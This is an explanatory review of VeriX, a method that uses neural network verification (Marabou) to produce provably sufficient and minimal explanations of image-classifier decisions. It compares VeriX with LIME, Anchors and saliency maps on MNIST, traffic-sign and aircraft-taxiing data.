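# VeriX: explaining neural network decisions with formal guarantees

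## The problem VeriX addresses and the tools it builds on

VeriX is a method that explains a single decision of a neural network and backs the explanation with a mathematical proof. It takes a trained network and one input, such as a picture of a road sign, and selects some of the input's features. A feature is one component of the input, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a text. The proof shows that as long as the selected features keep their values, the network's prediction stays the same, however the other features change within a set bound. Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett, all at Stanford University, first described the method in *VERIX* (December 2022) and presented it at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as *VeriX* (2023).

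Neural networks make predictions without giving reasons, and an explanation that another tool produces afterwards may be wrong. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that a dermatologist uses for diagnosis. Suppose an explanation lists only the patient's skin lesions (plaques, pustules, ulcers), but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones receive different diagnoses. The explanation is false, and it may hide a bias in the model. A proof would rule this out for changes within the bound. If such a change in skin tone could alter the diagnosis, the explanation could not be proved correct until skin tone was added to the listed features. The example is hypothetical, since the VeriX experiments include no medical model. It also works best if skin tone is a separate input feature. In a photograph, skin tone affects thousands of pixels, and bias would be harder to recognize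 from a list of pixels.

Wu (2024) says in a summary for general readers, also titled *VeriX*, that explainers without formal guarantees are inappropriate for high-risk uses. Whether that is fair depends on how those explainers work.

### Explanations without a proof

LIME, Anchors and saliency maps are heuristic attribution methods, meaning that they score or select important features without proving anything about them.

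LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. For an image, the procedure starts by cutting the picture into patches of similar pixels. It makes many variants of the picture, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the network's score for the class in question on every variant. It then fits a linear model g, with one weight per patch, by minimising

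Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the network's score on the variant z, z′ lists the patches still present in z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original. Limiting the number of patches with non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. The explanation consists of the patches with large positive weights.

LIME can be very useful for finding flaws in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. But LIME's explanation is only the best fit on average over the variants it happened to sample. A picture with 50 patches has about 10¹⁵ possible combinations of grey and intact patches, and LIME tries a few thousand. Patches can also change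 in ways other than turning grey. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the network is highly non-linear even close to the input.

Two years later the same team came closer to a guarantee. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define an anchor as a set of pieces of the input that almost suffices for the prediction. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" anchor a positive verdict because the model still predicts "positive" nearly every time the other words are replaced with similar ones. For images, the method keeps some segments and lays another picture over the rest. It starts with no segments and repeatedly adds the one that gives the highest estimated precision, which is the share of altered inputs that keep the original prediction. It stops once the precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and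 colleagues set at 0.95, so the definition itself allows one exception in twenty. The precision is also estimated from samples, which leaves a small chance that the true figure is below the threshold. It holds only for the chosen way of altering the input, so testing with other pictures pasted in reveals little about what would happen if the background were slightly darkened.

Saliency maps need no sampling. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate a class's score near a given image I by a linear function, w·I + b, where w is the gradient of the score at that image. Each pixel's score is the absolute value of its entry in w, or the largest of the three channels' absolute values if the image is in colour. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, so it is very quick. But the gradient describes the score only very close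 to the image. Suppose a class score depends on the brightness x of some pixel as max(0, x − 0.3). If the pixel is black (x = 0), the gradient is zero and the pixel appears unimportant on the map, although brightening it past 0.3 raises the score and might change the prediction.

### What a verifier proves

That formula is close to the building block of the networks VeriX explains. A ReLU network is a stack of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Since a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear. Once we know which ReLUs have positive inputs, the network reduces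 to one linear formula.

A network is locally robust at an input x if no small change to x alters its prediction. Write ε for the perturbation bound, the most by which any feature may change. Local robustness then means:

for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each feature i, the predicted class of x′ is the predicted class of x.

For images, ε is a fraction of the full brightness range, so ε = 5% lets each pixel get lighter or darker by up to 5% of that range. All pixels may change at once, each by a different amount, so the region contains infinitely many images and no finite sample can cover it. A narrower version of the question lets only some features change and holds the rest fixed. VeriX repeatedly uses a verifier to answer these narrower questions.

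A verifier is a program that proves a property of a network for every input in a region, or finds an input that violates it. The VeriX code uses an open-source verifier called Marabou, and all three VeriX authors are among the large group who described its second version, Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*. Marabou turns the question round and looks for a violation. A toy network from a tutorial by Isac (2026), *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, makes this concrete. It has two inputs and three ReLU neurons,

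v₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), v₂ = max(0, −2v₁), v₃ = max(0, v₁),

and its output is y = v₂ + 2v₃. Let both inputs range from 1 to 2, and ask whether y can equal −1. Neither v₂ nor v₃ can be negative, so y cannot be negative either. The result is UNSAT (unsatisfiable): no such input exists, which proves that y is never −1 in this region. If the question is whether y can equal 2, the result is SAT, together with a concrete input, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

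On a real network, Marabou has to search through cases. It first passes the linear part of the problem to a solver, ignoring the requirement that each ReLU output the maximum of zero and its input. If even this easier problem has no solution, the property holds. If the solver finds a solution that satisfies every ReLU, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou picks a ReLU, splits the problem into the case where its input is positive and the case where its output is zero, and repeats the process on each case. The property holds only if every branch ends in a contradiction. With n ReLUs, the tree of cases can grow to about 2ⁿ branches.

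Much of the engineering goes into shrinking this tree, mainly by bound propagation. Starting from the range of each input, the program computes a range, layer by layer, that is certain to contain each neuron's value. If the predicted class still scores higher than every other class in the worst case these ranges allow, the property holds and no search is necessary. However, the computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones. For example, when a neuron computes the difference between two numbers that always rise and fall together, simple bounds are computed as if the two varied independently. Bound propagation alone therefore fails to prove some properties that do hold.

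A verifier is sound if it answers "proved" only when the property holds. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, and so proves every property that holds. In theory, Marabou's search with splitting is both sound and complete for ReLU networks, while bound propagation by itself is sound but incomplete. But De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) point out in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* that verifiers routinely run under a time limit on large networks, and a complete method that runs out of time returns no answer. VeriX can tolerate a timeout, which may leave unnecessary features in the explanation but does not affect the guarantee. A false "proved" would invalidate the guarantee. Partly for this reason, Marabou 2.0 can produce a certificate with an UNSAT result. The certificate records the whole search tree, with a short arithmetical proof of contradiction at each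 leaf, and a checking routine then goes through it. As of 2024, this mode did not work with some of Marabou's features, including parallel solving.

### Earlier explanations with a proof

Research in this field often uses three datasets of small labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. GTSRB contains colour images of German traffic signs, which the VeriX experiments use at 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, also at 32 × 32 pixels.

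The idea of a set of features that provably suffices for a prediction is older than VeriX. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) credit a first step to work on Bayesian network classifiers from the same year. Their own paper, *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2019, applied the idea to neural networks. The procedure starts with every feature fixed, then releases them one at a time, using a solver to check whether the features still fixed force the prediction. If they do, the released feature stays free. Otherwise, it is fixed again.

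The procedure can produce different explanations for the same input. One toy model takes two whole numbers and outputs 2 if neither is positive and 1 otherwise. For the input (3, 2) the output is 1, and either number alone guarantees it. Which number becomes the explanation depends only on which one the procedure releases first.

A released feature could take any value, which is a severe demand. On MNIST, Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3. Even so, an explanation contained on average 64% of the 784 pixels. When the procedure ran from the top left to the bottom right, it released the top of the image and kept the bottom, which they considered logically correct but unhelpful to some users. They got different explanations when they released the pixels far from the centre first, or the dark pixels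 first.

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, limited the changes. They studied models that classify film reviews and tweets as positive or negative. Such a model represents each word as a vector of numbers, and they let a free word move only within a region around its vector, either a ball of radius ε or a box just large enough to hold the vectors of the k most similar words. They argue that without a limit, the only sufficient set would in most cases be the entire text. This can happen even with a small ball. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation is already the whole review at ε = 0.1. They used boxes in their main experiments because they found them easier to tune and faster to verify. For the checks, they used two verifiers, Marabou and Neurify.

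Their method can also test for the kind of bias in the dermatology example. The user lists the words that should not matter and asks for a sufficient set that contains none of them. If no such set exists, the decision depends on those words. For some film reviews, the decision depended on proper names. La Malfa and colleagues also used their method to check anchors, and few were robust despite their high precision.

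VeriX extended bounded changes from text to images. La Malfa and colleagues had already defined their box of similar words as a continuous region, and their ball is the same kind of region that VeriX uses. Wu and colleagues undersell this earlier work when they present VeriX as a move from discrete to continuous changes, on the ground that a box of similar words amounts to a finite set of words. VeriX differs in having more features to test, 784 or 1,024 pixels instead of at most 100 words, and in also covering networks that estimate a quantity instead of choosing a class.

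With so many features, the order in which VeriX tests them matters a good deal. Ignatiev and colleagues had ordered pixels by position or brightness. VeriX changes one pixel at a time, measures how far the network's confidence falls, and tries to release the least sensitive pixels first. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) inspired this approach by covering parts of an image to find out which ones mattered for its classification. The heuristic is similar to LIME's use of greyed-out patches. It influences which explanation VeriX produces, while the verifier ensures that the explanation is true.

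The last addition is counterfactuals, concrete nearby inputs on which the network gives a different prediction. Whenever the verifier refutes the claim that a feature can vary freely, it returns a counterexample, which is also a counterfactual. VeriX keeps these and, if the verifier always reaches an answer, provides one for each feature in the explanation without extra computation. Wu and colleagues say they are the first to note this relationship, which is true only in the narrow sense that giving users the counterexamples as part of the explanation was new. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had already related explanations to adversarial examples (inputs altered to change the prediction) in a separate 2019 paper, which La Malfa and colleagues cite, and one of La Malfa and colleagues' own algorithms uses counterexamples to steer its search.

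## What VeriX counts as an explanation and how it finds one

VeriX counts a set of input features as an explanation if it can prove that varying the other features won't change the prediction. Every feature in the set must also be necessary, which VeriX shows by finding a counterfactual.

### The definition

Let f be the network and x = (x₁, …, xₘ) the input. Split the features into two groups, A and B. Wu and colleagues call A a robust explanation if

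for every x′ that agrees with x on A and satisfies ‖x′_B − x_B‖ₚ ≤ ε: |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

The norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the size of the change to the features in B, where p can be 1, 2 or ∞. With p = ∞, the norm is the largest change to any one feature, so each feature in B can change by up to ε regardless of the others. With p = 1, it is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2, it is the Euclidean distance, so in both cases ε limits the combined change across all the features in B. All the examples below use p = ∞ unless they name another norm.

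The tolerance δ is for networks that output a number, such as an aircraft's distance from a centre line. Almost any change to a picture shifts such an output slightly, so without a tolerance hardly any pixel would count as irrelevant. For a classifier, f(x) is the predicted class, and the condition is f(x′) = f(x).

The full set of features always passes this test, because nothing is left to vary. Hence the other condition. A robust explanation A is minimal if

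for every feature i in A, there is an x′ that agrees with x on the rest of A, changes i and the features in B by at most ε, and gives |f(x′) − f(x)| > δ.

In other words, dropping any one feature from A would break the guarantee.

Wu and colleagues call such a minimal explanation "optimal", which can mislead. They took the term from La Malfa and colleagues, who used it in a stronger sense. There, the user gives each word a cost, and an optimal explanation is a robust one with the lowest total cost. If all words have the same cost, it is the smallest robust explanation. A minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in which {x₁} is enough by itself, but {x₂, x₃} is also minimal because neither x₂ nor x₃ is enough alone.

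VeriX looks for a minimal explanation, which may not be the smallest one, because finding the smallest would take too much computation. It would require searching through exponentially many minimal explanations, according to *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents VeriX+, the same Stanford group's improved version of the method.

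### The algorithm

VeriX starts with A and B both empty and goes through the features in a traversal order chosen beforehand. For each feature i, it does the following:

1. It lets i and every feature already in B vary within ε, and fixes all the others at their original values, including those it has not tested yet.
2. It asks the verifier whether the prediction can change.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, i is irrelevant and goes into B.
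4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, i goes into A, and VeriX keeps the counterexample as the counterfactual for i.

This takes one question per feature, so 784 for an MNIST digit. Each question can involve several proofs, because the verifier has to rule out the nine other digits.

VeriX tests each feature by varying it jointly with all those it has already released. Testing every feature alone and discarding all those that cannot change the prediction would be unsound, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, because two features that cannot change the prediction individually can still change it together.

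### A worked example

Take a model with three features and the score

0.4a + 0.6b + 1.0c − 1.4.

The prediction is "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. The input (1, 1, 1) has a score of 0.6. With ε = 0.5, each free feature can fall to 0.5. All the weights are positive, so the score is lowest when every free feature is at 0.5, and simple arithmetic can replace the verifier.

| Traversal order | Feature tested | Free to vary | Lowest score | Result |
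|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | a | 0.4 | irrelevant |
| | b | a, b | 0.1 | irrelevant |
| | c | a, b, c | −0.4 | in the explanation |
| c, a, b | c | c | 0.1 | irrelevant |
| | a | c, a | −0.1 | in the explanation |
| | b | c, b | −0.2 | in the explanation |

The order a, b, c gives the explanation {c}, and the order c, a, b gives {a, b}. Both explanations are minimal, and they share no features.

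In the run that gives {c}, one possible counterfactual for c is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which also changes the two irrelevant features, a and b. It has to change at least one of them, because lowering c to 0.5 with a and b still at 1 leaves the score at 0.1, and the answer is still "yes". So a counterfactual in VeriX shows that fixing the rest of the explanation is not enough to guarantee the answer once this feature is free. It does not show the effect of changing the feature alone.

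The word "irrelevant" also applies only relative to one explanation. Suppose that this model makes a diagnosis and that a stands for the patient's skin tone. The explanation {c} omits skin tone and correctly guarantees that, as long as c stays at 1, no change to a and b within the bound alters the diagnosis. Now consider a second patient with b = 1 and c = 0.5. The score is now 0.4a − 0.3, so the diagnosis is "yes" at a = 1 and "no" at a = 0.5. Skin tone decides this patient's diagnosis, and the first patient's explanation does not show this. A proof about one input can rule out that kind of bias only for that input, not for the whole model.

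The counterexamples also show why there are exactly two minimal explanations here. At ε = 0.5, the answer changes only if c falls together with a or with b. A robust explanation must therefore contain at least one feature from {a, c} and at least one from {b, c}, or one of these pairs would be free to change the answer. The minimal sets that meet this requirement are {c} and {a, b}. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that this works in general for bounded changes. A group of features is decisive if changing them within ε can alter the prediction, but changing only some of them cannot. The minimal explanations are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every decisive group.

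One of La Malfa and colleagues' algorithms uses this relationship to find the smallest explanation. It collects counterexamples, notes which words changed in each, proposes the smallest set of words that includes at least one changed word from every counterexample, and has a verifier check the proposal. If the check fails, the algorithm adds the new counterexample to its collection and tries again. They found that this often struggled to converge, especially when the words could change a lot, and they had to add a search for counterexamples that change only a few words. Their texts had at most 100 words, which is probably why VeriX does not try this with hundreds of pixels.

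Real images also have many minimal explanations. Wu and colleagues ran VeriX on an MNIST "0" with the pixels in random orders and showed eight explanations with no pixel common to all of them. For a "priority road" sign, they showed six explanations with no common pixel. If changing one pixel by at most ε could change the prediction, every robust explanation would have to contain that pixel. No pixel is in all eight explanations of the "0", so changing a single pixel within that bound cannot make the network classify the image as another digit.

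### Why the result is robust and minimal

Throughout the run, the features in B can vary together without changing the prediction. This is trivially true at the start, when B is empty. It stays true because VeriX adds a feature to B only after the verifier has proved that the prediction stays the same when that feature and all of B vary together. By the end, every feature is in either A or B, so A is a robust explanation. This proof requires the verifier to be sound, but it holds for any order of features.

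The explanation A is minimal because every feature i in it is necessary. When VeriX tested i, the irrelevant features found so far formed a set Bᵢ, and the verifier returned a counterexample in which only i and features in Bᵢ had changed. The definition of minimality concerns the final set B, which may be much larger, but VeriX never removes a feature from B, so Bᵢ is contained in B. Wu and colleagues' proof uses the same symbol for both sets and so omits this step. Because B contains Bᵢ, the counterexample still lies in the region where i and all of B may vary, with the features that joined B later at their original values. Dropping i from A would therefore break the guarantee.

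The toy model illustrates this with ε = 1 and the order c, a, b. VeriX tests c first, and the verifier finds the counterexample (1, 1, 0), which has a score of −0.4. Feature a is then found to be irrelevant and b is not, so the explanation is {b, c}. The verifier found the counterexample for c while a was still fixed, but it remains valid once a is free, because a is still allowed to be 1. VeriX therefore could not drop c whichever other features were free.

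Huang and Marques-Silva explicitly state the underlying property that adding features to a robust explanation always gives another robust explanation, because fixing more features can only shrink the region. They use it to prove the same one-by-one algorithm correct, and note that versions of the algorithm have long existed in other fields. The property also implies that no group of features can be dropped from a minimal explanation A without losing robustness, even though the definition of minimality only considers dropping one feature at a time. If A stayed robust without some group, it would also be robust with all but one of the group's features put back. That one feature could then have been dropped alone, which minimality excludes.

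### When the verifier has no answer

To guarantee that the explanation A is minimal, VeriX needs a counterexample for every feature in it, but a verifier that is incomplete or runs out of time may not find one. VeriX then adds the feature to the explanation as a precaution, without a counterfactual. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the resulting explanation is still robust, because B contains only features that the verifier has cleared, but it may not be minimal.

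De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban give an example using a network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data. At ε = 0.6, the verifier proves the first five features irrelevant and finds a counterexample for the sixth. It times out on the seventh, proves the eighth irrelevant and times out on the ninth. The explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9, but the verifier has shown only feature 6 to be necessary. Features 7 and 9 may also be necessary, or they may be irrelevant but too hard for the verifier to check in the time allowed.

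This problem is worse with a verifier that uses only bound propagation. When its bounds are too wide to prove the property, it produces no counterexample, so there is no evidence that any particular feature in the explanation matters. A large explanation could mean either that the prediction depends on many pixels or that the bounds were loose, and readers can't tell which from the explanation alone.

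### Choosing the traversal order

Since the order determines which minimal explanation VeriX finds, a good order can make the explanation much shorter. VeriX tests the least sensitive features first. To measure sensitivity, it either deletes a feature (sets it to 0) or inverts it (replaces a brightness of xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ), and computes

sᵢ = confidence on x − confidence on x with feature i changed.

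This needs only one ordinary run of the network per feature, which is cheap next to a proof.

In the toy model, deleting a, b or c lowers the score by 0.4, 0.6 or 1.0, so the sensitivity order is a, b, c, which leads to the smallest explanation, {c}. The score can fall by just under 0.6 before the answer changes, and each released feature uses up some of this margin. Starting with the features that use the least margin therefore allows the most features to be released. For a linear score, ranking the features by how much a change of ε can lower the score always yields the smallest explanation. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so the ranking is only a guess at the best order.

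Wu and colleagues compared ordering pixels by sensitivity with ordering them at random. On MNIST, explanations averaged 180.6 pixels (23% of the image) with the sensitivity order and 294.2 (38%) with random orders. On GTSRB, the averages were 357.0 pixels (35%) and 383.5 (37%), respectively. The sensitivity order therefore shortened explanations by 39% for digits but only 7% for traffic signs.

Deletion and inversion ignore ε, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the VeriX+ paper. Setting a white pixel to black is a far bigger change than darkening it by 5%, and the pixels that matter most under the big change may not matter most under the small one. Deletion also leaves black pixels unchanged, and inversion leaves medium-grey ones unchanged. Each method therefore gives those pixels a sensitivity of zero, and VeriX checks them first, even if a small change to them would matter a great deal.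 VeriX+ replaces the ranking with one that takes ε into account.

Boumazouza and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that the procedure is circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. I don't think it is circular, because the proofs in VeriX do not rely on the ranking. A bad ranking yields a longer explanation that is just as true. But the ranking is an unproven heuristic, and it determines which of many minimal explanations with the same guarantee the user sees.

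### Choosing ε

The perturbation bound affects the explanation at least as much as the order does. With the order a, b, c, the toy model gives:

| ε | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | none of the features |
| 0.5 | {c} |
| 1 | {b, c} |

At ε = 0.25, the score stays at 0.1 or above even if all three features fall together. The empty set is then a valid explanation, but it shows only that the network is locally robust at this input. The explanation also depends on the type of norm. With p = 1 and ε = 0.5, the changes to the three features can total at most 0.5, so the score can fall by at most 0.5 and the explanation is again empty.

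A bound that is too loose can force every feature into the explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a three-feature classifier whose only explanation is the whole input if the features can take any value. Once they limit the total change to 1, a single feature is enough.

Wu and colleagues show the effect on a picture of a "0" from MNIST. They lower ε from 100% to 10% in steps of ten percentage points and colour each pixel by the step at which it becomes irrelevant. At 100%, where a pixel can take any brightness, only a small part of the image is irrelevant. The irrelevant area grows as ε shrinks, and at 1% it covers the whole image. They remark that choosing ε is not trivial, since the choice can make anywhere from a few pixels to nearly all of them irrelevant. The coloured picture is a sensible response because it shows the results for a range of bounds instead of a single arbitrary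 one.

A pixel that is irrelevant at one ε can be part of VeriX's explanation at a smaller ε, although such a picture suggests otherwise. In the toy model with the order c, a, b, feature a is irrelevant at ε = 1, where the explanation is {b, c}, but belongs to the explanation {a, b} at ε = 0.5. The tighter bound lets VeriX release c first, and c then uses up most of the margin. The old explanation {b, c} is still robust at 0.5, since a smaller bound only removes possible changes, but it is no longer minimal. The number of minimal explanations can also rise or fall as the bound grows. Here it falls from two at ε = 0.5 to one at ε = 1, although Huang and Marques-Silva say that it never falls.

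The network itself does not determine a correct ε. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest choosing it according to how much robustness the user wants or how wide a range of inputs the explanation should cover. That is reasonable when the changes have a physical meaning, such as a known amount of sensor noise. For a photograph, it is harder to justify a limit of 5% over 10%, and two people who choose different limits can get different explanations of the same decision, both with valid proofs.

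## What the explanations show, and how they compare with LIME, Anchors and saliency maps

### Digits and traffic signs

VeriX's explanation of a "2" from MNIST contains black pixels from the background as well as white pixels from the stroke, whereas most people would point to the shape of the stroke. Wu and colleagues suggest that if black pixels on the left or in the middle turned white, the network might classify the image as a "0" or a "3". If the white pixels at the bottom turned black, it might answer "7". For a "1", they marked which pixels in the explanation have counterfactuals that the network classifies as "8", "5" or "2".

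VeriX proves that the network's decision can depend on these background pixels. In the counterfactual for such a pixel, only that pixel and some irrelevant ones have changed. Restoring that pixel brings back the original prediction, because the remaining changes are all in irrelevant pixels. So the network classifies two images differently even though they differ in only one pixel.

VeriX doesn't prove that pixels outside the explanation don't matter, since another valid explanation may contain them. For traffic signs such as "keep right" and "50 mph", the explanations mostly contain the arrow or the number, and Wu and colleagues say that the network can safely disregard the surroundings. But VeriX proves only that the surroundings can vary within ε without changing the prediction, while the explanation's pixels stay fixed. In the main GTSRB experiments, ε was 0.5%, about one grey level out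 of 255.

The traversal order also influences which parts of a sign appear in the explanation. For "road work" and "no passing", which have dark shapes on a white background, the essential features were in the white background. This may be partly an artefact of the order. Wu and colleagues ordered the pixels of traffic signs by deletion, which tends to put dark pixels early, when VeriX can most easily leave pixels out of the explanation. White pixels come later and are more likely to be included.

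The order can change an explanation considerably. In the first VeriX+ paper, Wu and colleagues used two orders to explain a fully connected network's decision on a "30 mph" sign. The original sensitivity order gave an explanation of 276 pixels, largely scattered around the background. The improved VeriX+ order gave one of 117 pixels, mostly in the central region that contains the "30". The first explanation suggests that the background influences the network, and the second suggests that the number does. Both have valid proofs, so neither settles which part of the image matters more.

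The type of network probably explains some of the contrast between the explanations for digits and those for signs. The digit network was fully connected, so each neuron in its first layer received every pixel, whereas the first layers of the convolutional sign network combined neighbouring pixels. Wu and colleagues found that convolutional digit networks gave less scattered explanations. They also report that several more complicated digit networks still depended on the background.

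### Aircraft taxiing

VeriX's most practical test used TaxiNet, a set of pictures from a camera on an aircraft's right wing. Wu and colleagues cropped the pictures to the taxiway and shrank them to 27 × 54 grey pixels. They trained a network to estimate from each one how far the aircraft is from the centreline, so that a controller could correct its position. In the six examples they show, the estimate is within about 0.2 metres of the true distance, but the average error on the test set was 0.82 metres.

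With ε at 5%, the explanations mainly contain the centreline and a more distant line. Some also include the bottom middle of the picture, where there is no line. This empty area is similar to the black background of the digits, since a line there would indicate a different position.

The guarantee doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that modest changes, such as a change in brightness due to the weather, will not compromise taxiing. It requires the pixels in the explanation to keep their exact values, and the weather would change those too. If the estimate stayed within the tolerance under every change of up to 5% across the whole picture, the explanation would be empty. Each counterfactual the verifier finds proves that some change within 5% pushes the estimate outside the tolerance. The tolerance is also measured from the network's own estimate, which may be wrong.

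### The comparison with Anchors and LIME

Wu and colleagues compared the average size of the explanations and the time needed to produce one:

| Method | MNIST: pixels | MNIST: seconds | GTSRB: pixels | GTSRB: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 180.6 (23%) | 175 | 357.0 (35%) | 854 |
| Anchors | 494.9 (63%) | 13 | 557.7 (54%) | 26 |
| LIME | 432.8 (55%) | 9 | 452.9 (44%) | 8 |

VeriX's explanations were the smallest but took 13 to 109 times as long to compute. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the VeriX+ paper, reports that VeriX+ also produced much smaller explanations than LIME and Anchors but took more time.

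Wu and colleagues also tested whether the anchors were sufficient. For each of 100 anchors per dataset, they kept the anchor's pixels and replaced the rest of the image with other images from the same dataset. An anchor passed only if the prediction never changed.

| Replacements per image | MNIST anchors that passed | GTSRB anchors that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
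| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

In one failure, the network classified a "keep right" sign with a new background as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. The paper reports 100% robustness for VeriX, based on the proof, not on this test.

The test is much stricter than the standard Anchors is designed to meet. If every anchor had a precision of exactly 0.95, the usual threshold, and the replacements were independent, about 60% of anchors would survive 10 replacements and fewer than 1% would survive 100. The actual anchors did considerably better.

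The two robustness figures also refer to very different changes. Replacing the background can turn a black pixel white, while VeriX's guarantee covers changes of 5% on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB. The proof does not show that a VeriX explanation would hold if another image replaced the background. Wu and colleagues did not run this test on LIME, because LIME does not primarily aim for robustness.

The size comparison also depends on the settings. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) notes that LIME takes the desired explanation size as an input. Anchors selects whole segments, so its explanations can't be more precise than the segmentation. In a picture of a "keep right" sign with strong light behind it, the segmentation was poor and the anchor included an area outside the sign.

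The size of VeriX's explanations depends on ε, the amount each pixel can change. In the VeriX+ experiments, the original VeriX method averaged 569 pixels on a convolutional GTSRB network at ε = 1%, slightly more than the 558 pixels for Anchors in the earlier comparison. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the network was similar but trained separately and the average left out images with an empty explanation. Still, VeriX's explanations for traffic signs may well no longer be smaller than those from Anchors if each pixel can change by two or three grey levels instead of one.

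In July 2026, a different team (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues) tested VeriX in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*. They kept each explanation's pixels, replaced the others 500 times with pixels from images of one chosen class, and measured how often the prediction did not switch to that class. They had adapted LIME and Anchors to look for small sets of features that keep the prediction with high probability.

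| Method | MNIST: features | MNIST: prediction held | GTSRB: features | GTSRB: prediction held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 472 | 99% | 765 | 93% |
| Anchors (adapted) | 42 | 94% | 75 | 56% |
| LIME (adapted) | 44 | 93% | 47 | 60% |

VeriX performed best, even though these changes are far outside what its guarantee covers. But its explanations were about ten times as large as the others, which left far fewer pixels free to change. A heuristic called Prototype, which compares the image with a similar one from the dataset, reached 100% on GTSRB with 783 features and no proof. VeriX's lead may therefore come largely from fixing more pixels. On MNIST, the adapted LIME and Anchors came close to VeriX with a small fraction of the features, which suggests that heuristics can find nearly sufficient sets when designed to.

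They do much worse by an exact standard. The 2019 study checked explanations of models that use tables of personal data, and allowed the remaining features to take any value. It called an explanation optimistic if it left out features needed to guarantee the prediction. The share of optimistic explanations was:

| Dataset | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| adult | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
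| recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| compas | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| german | 85.3% | 99.7% |

In this comparison, a single exception is enough for an explanation to fail, however unlikely that combination of values is in real data. The results show that people shouldn't read LIME or Anchors explanations as guarantees, but they don't show how often those explanations would mislead people in practice.

### Evidence on saliency maps

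Wu and colleagues did not compare VeriX with gradient saliency maps. VeriX uses its sensitivity map only to order the pixels. A saliency map has no natural cut-off between important and unimportant pixels, so someone must choose one before the map can be tested for sufficiency. Given a cut-off, such as the top 200 pixels, a complete verifier could determine whether those pixels are sufficient by fixing them and letting all the others vary within ε.

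The closest evidence comes from *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, CVPR 2023), which compares saliency maps with nine other heuristic methods and with the paper's own method, EVA, which uses verified bounds. One measure, insertion, adds pixels to an image in order of importance and records how quickly the score of the predicted class rises. Another uses an adversarial attack to find how small a change to the top-ranked pixels can alter the prediction.

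| | Saliency map | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: insertion (higher is better) | 0.633 | 0.736 |
| MNIST: change needed (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| CIFAR-10: insertion | 0.172 | 0.290 |
| CIFAR-10: change needed | 0.026 | 0.025 |

Saliency maps were almost as good as EVA at finding pixels where a small change alters the prediction, but clearly worse at finding pixels that restore it. This makes sense because a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, and a prediction can be sensitive to a pixel that isn't part of a small sufficient set. Insertion, which tests how well the chosen pixels restore the prediction, is only a rough test of sufficiency because it tries one kind of filler for the missing pixels and proves nothing about others.

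### Two other approaches that use verification

EVA divides an image into a 12 × 12 grid and gives each cell an importance score. It first lets every pixel vary within ε and uses bound propagation to compute the overlap between classes, which is the highest score that any other class might reach minus the lowest score that the predicted class might reach. If the overlap is negative, no change within ε can alter the prediction. EVA then repeats the calculation with each cell held fixed in turn. A cell's importance is how much the overlap falls when that cell is fixed.

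The bounds cover every change within ε, which sampling cannot do. But EVA does not prove that the most important cells are sufficient together. Each computed overlap is also only an upper limit on the true overlap, so a cell's score partly reflects how loose the bounds are. Fel and colleagues found that tighter bounds raised the insertion score on MNIST from 0.588 to 0.736. For ImageNet's large photographs, they estimated the range of values in a late layer by random sampling, so the guarantee no longer holds.

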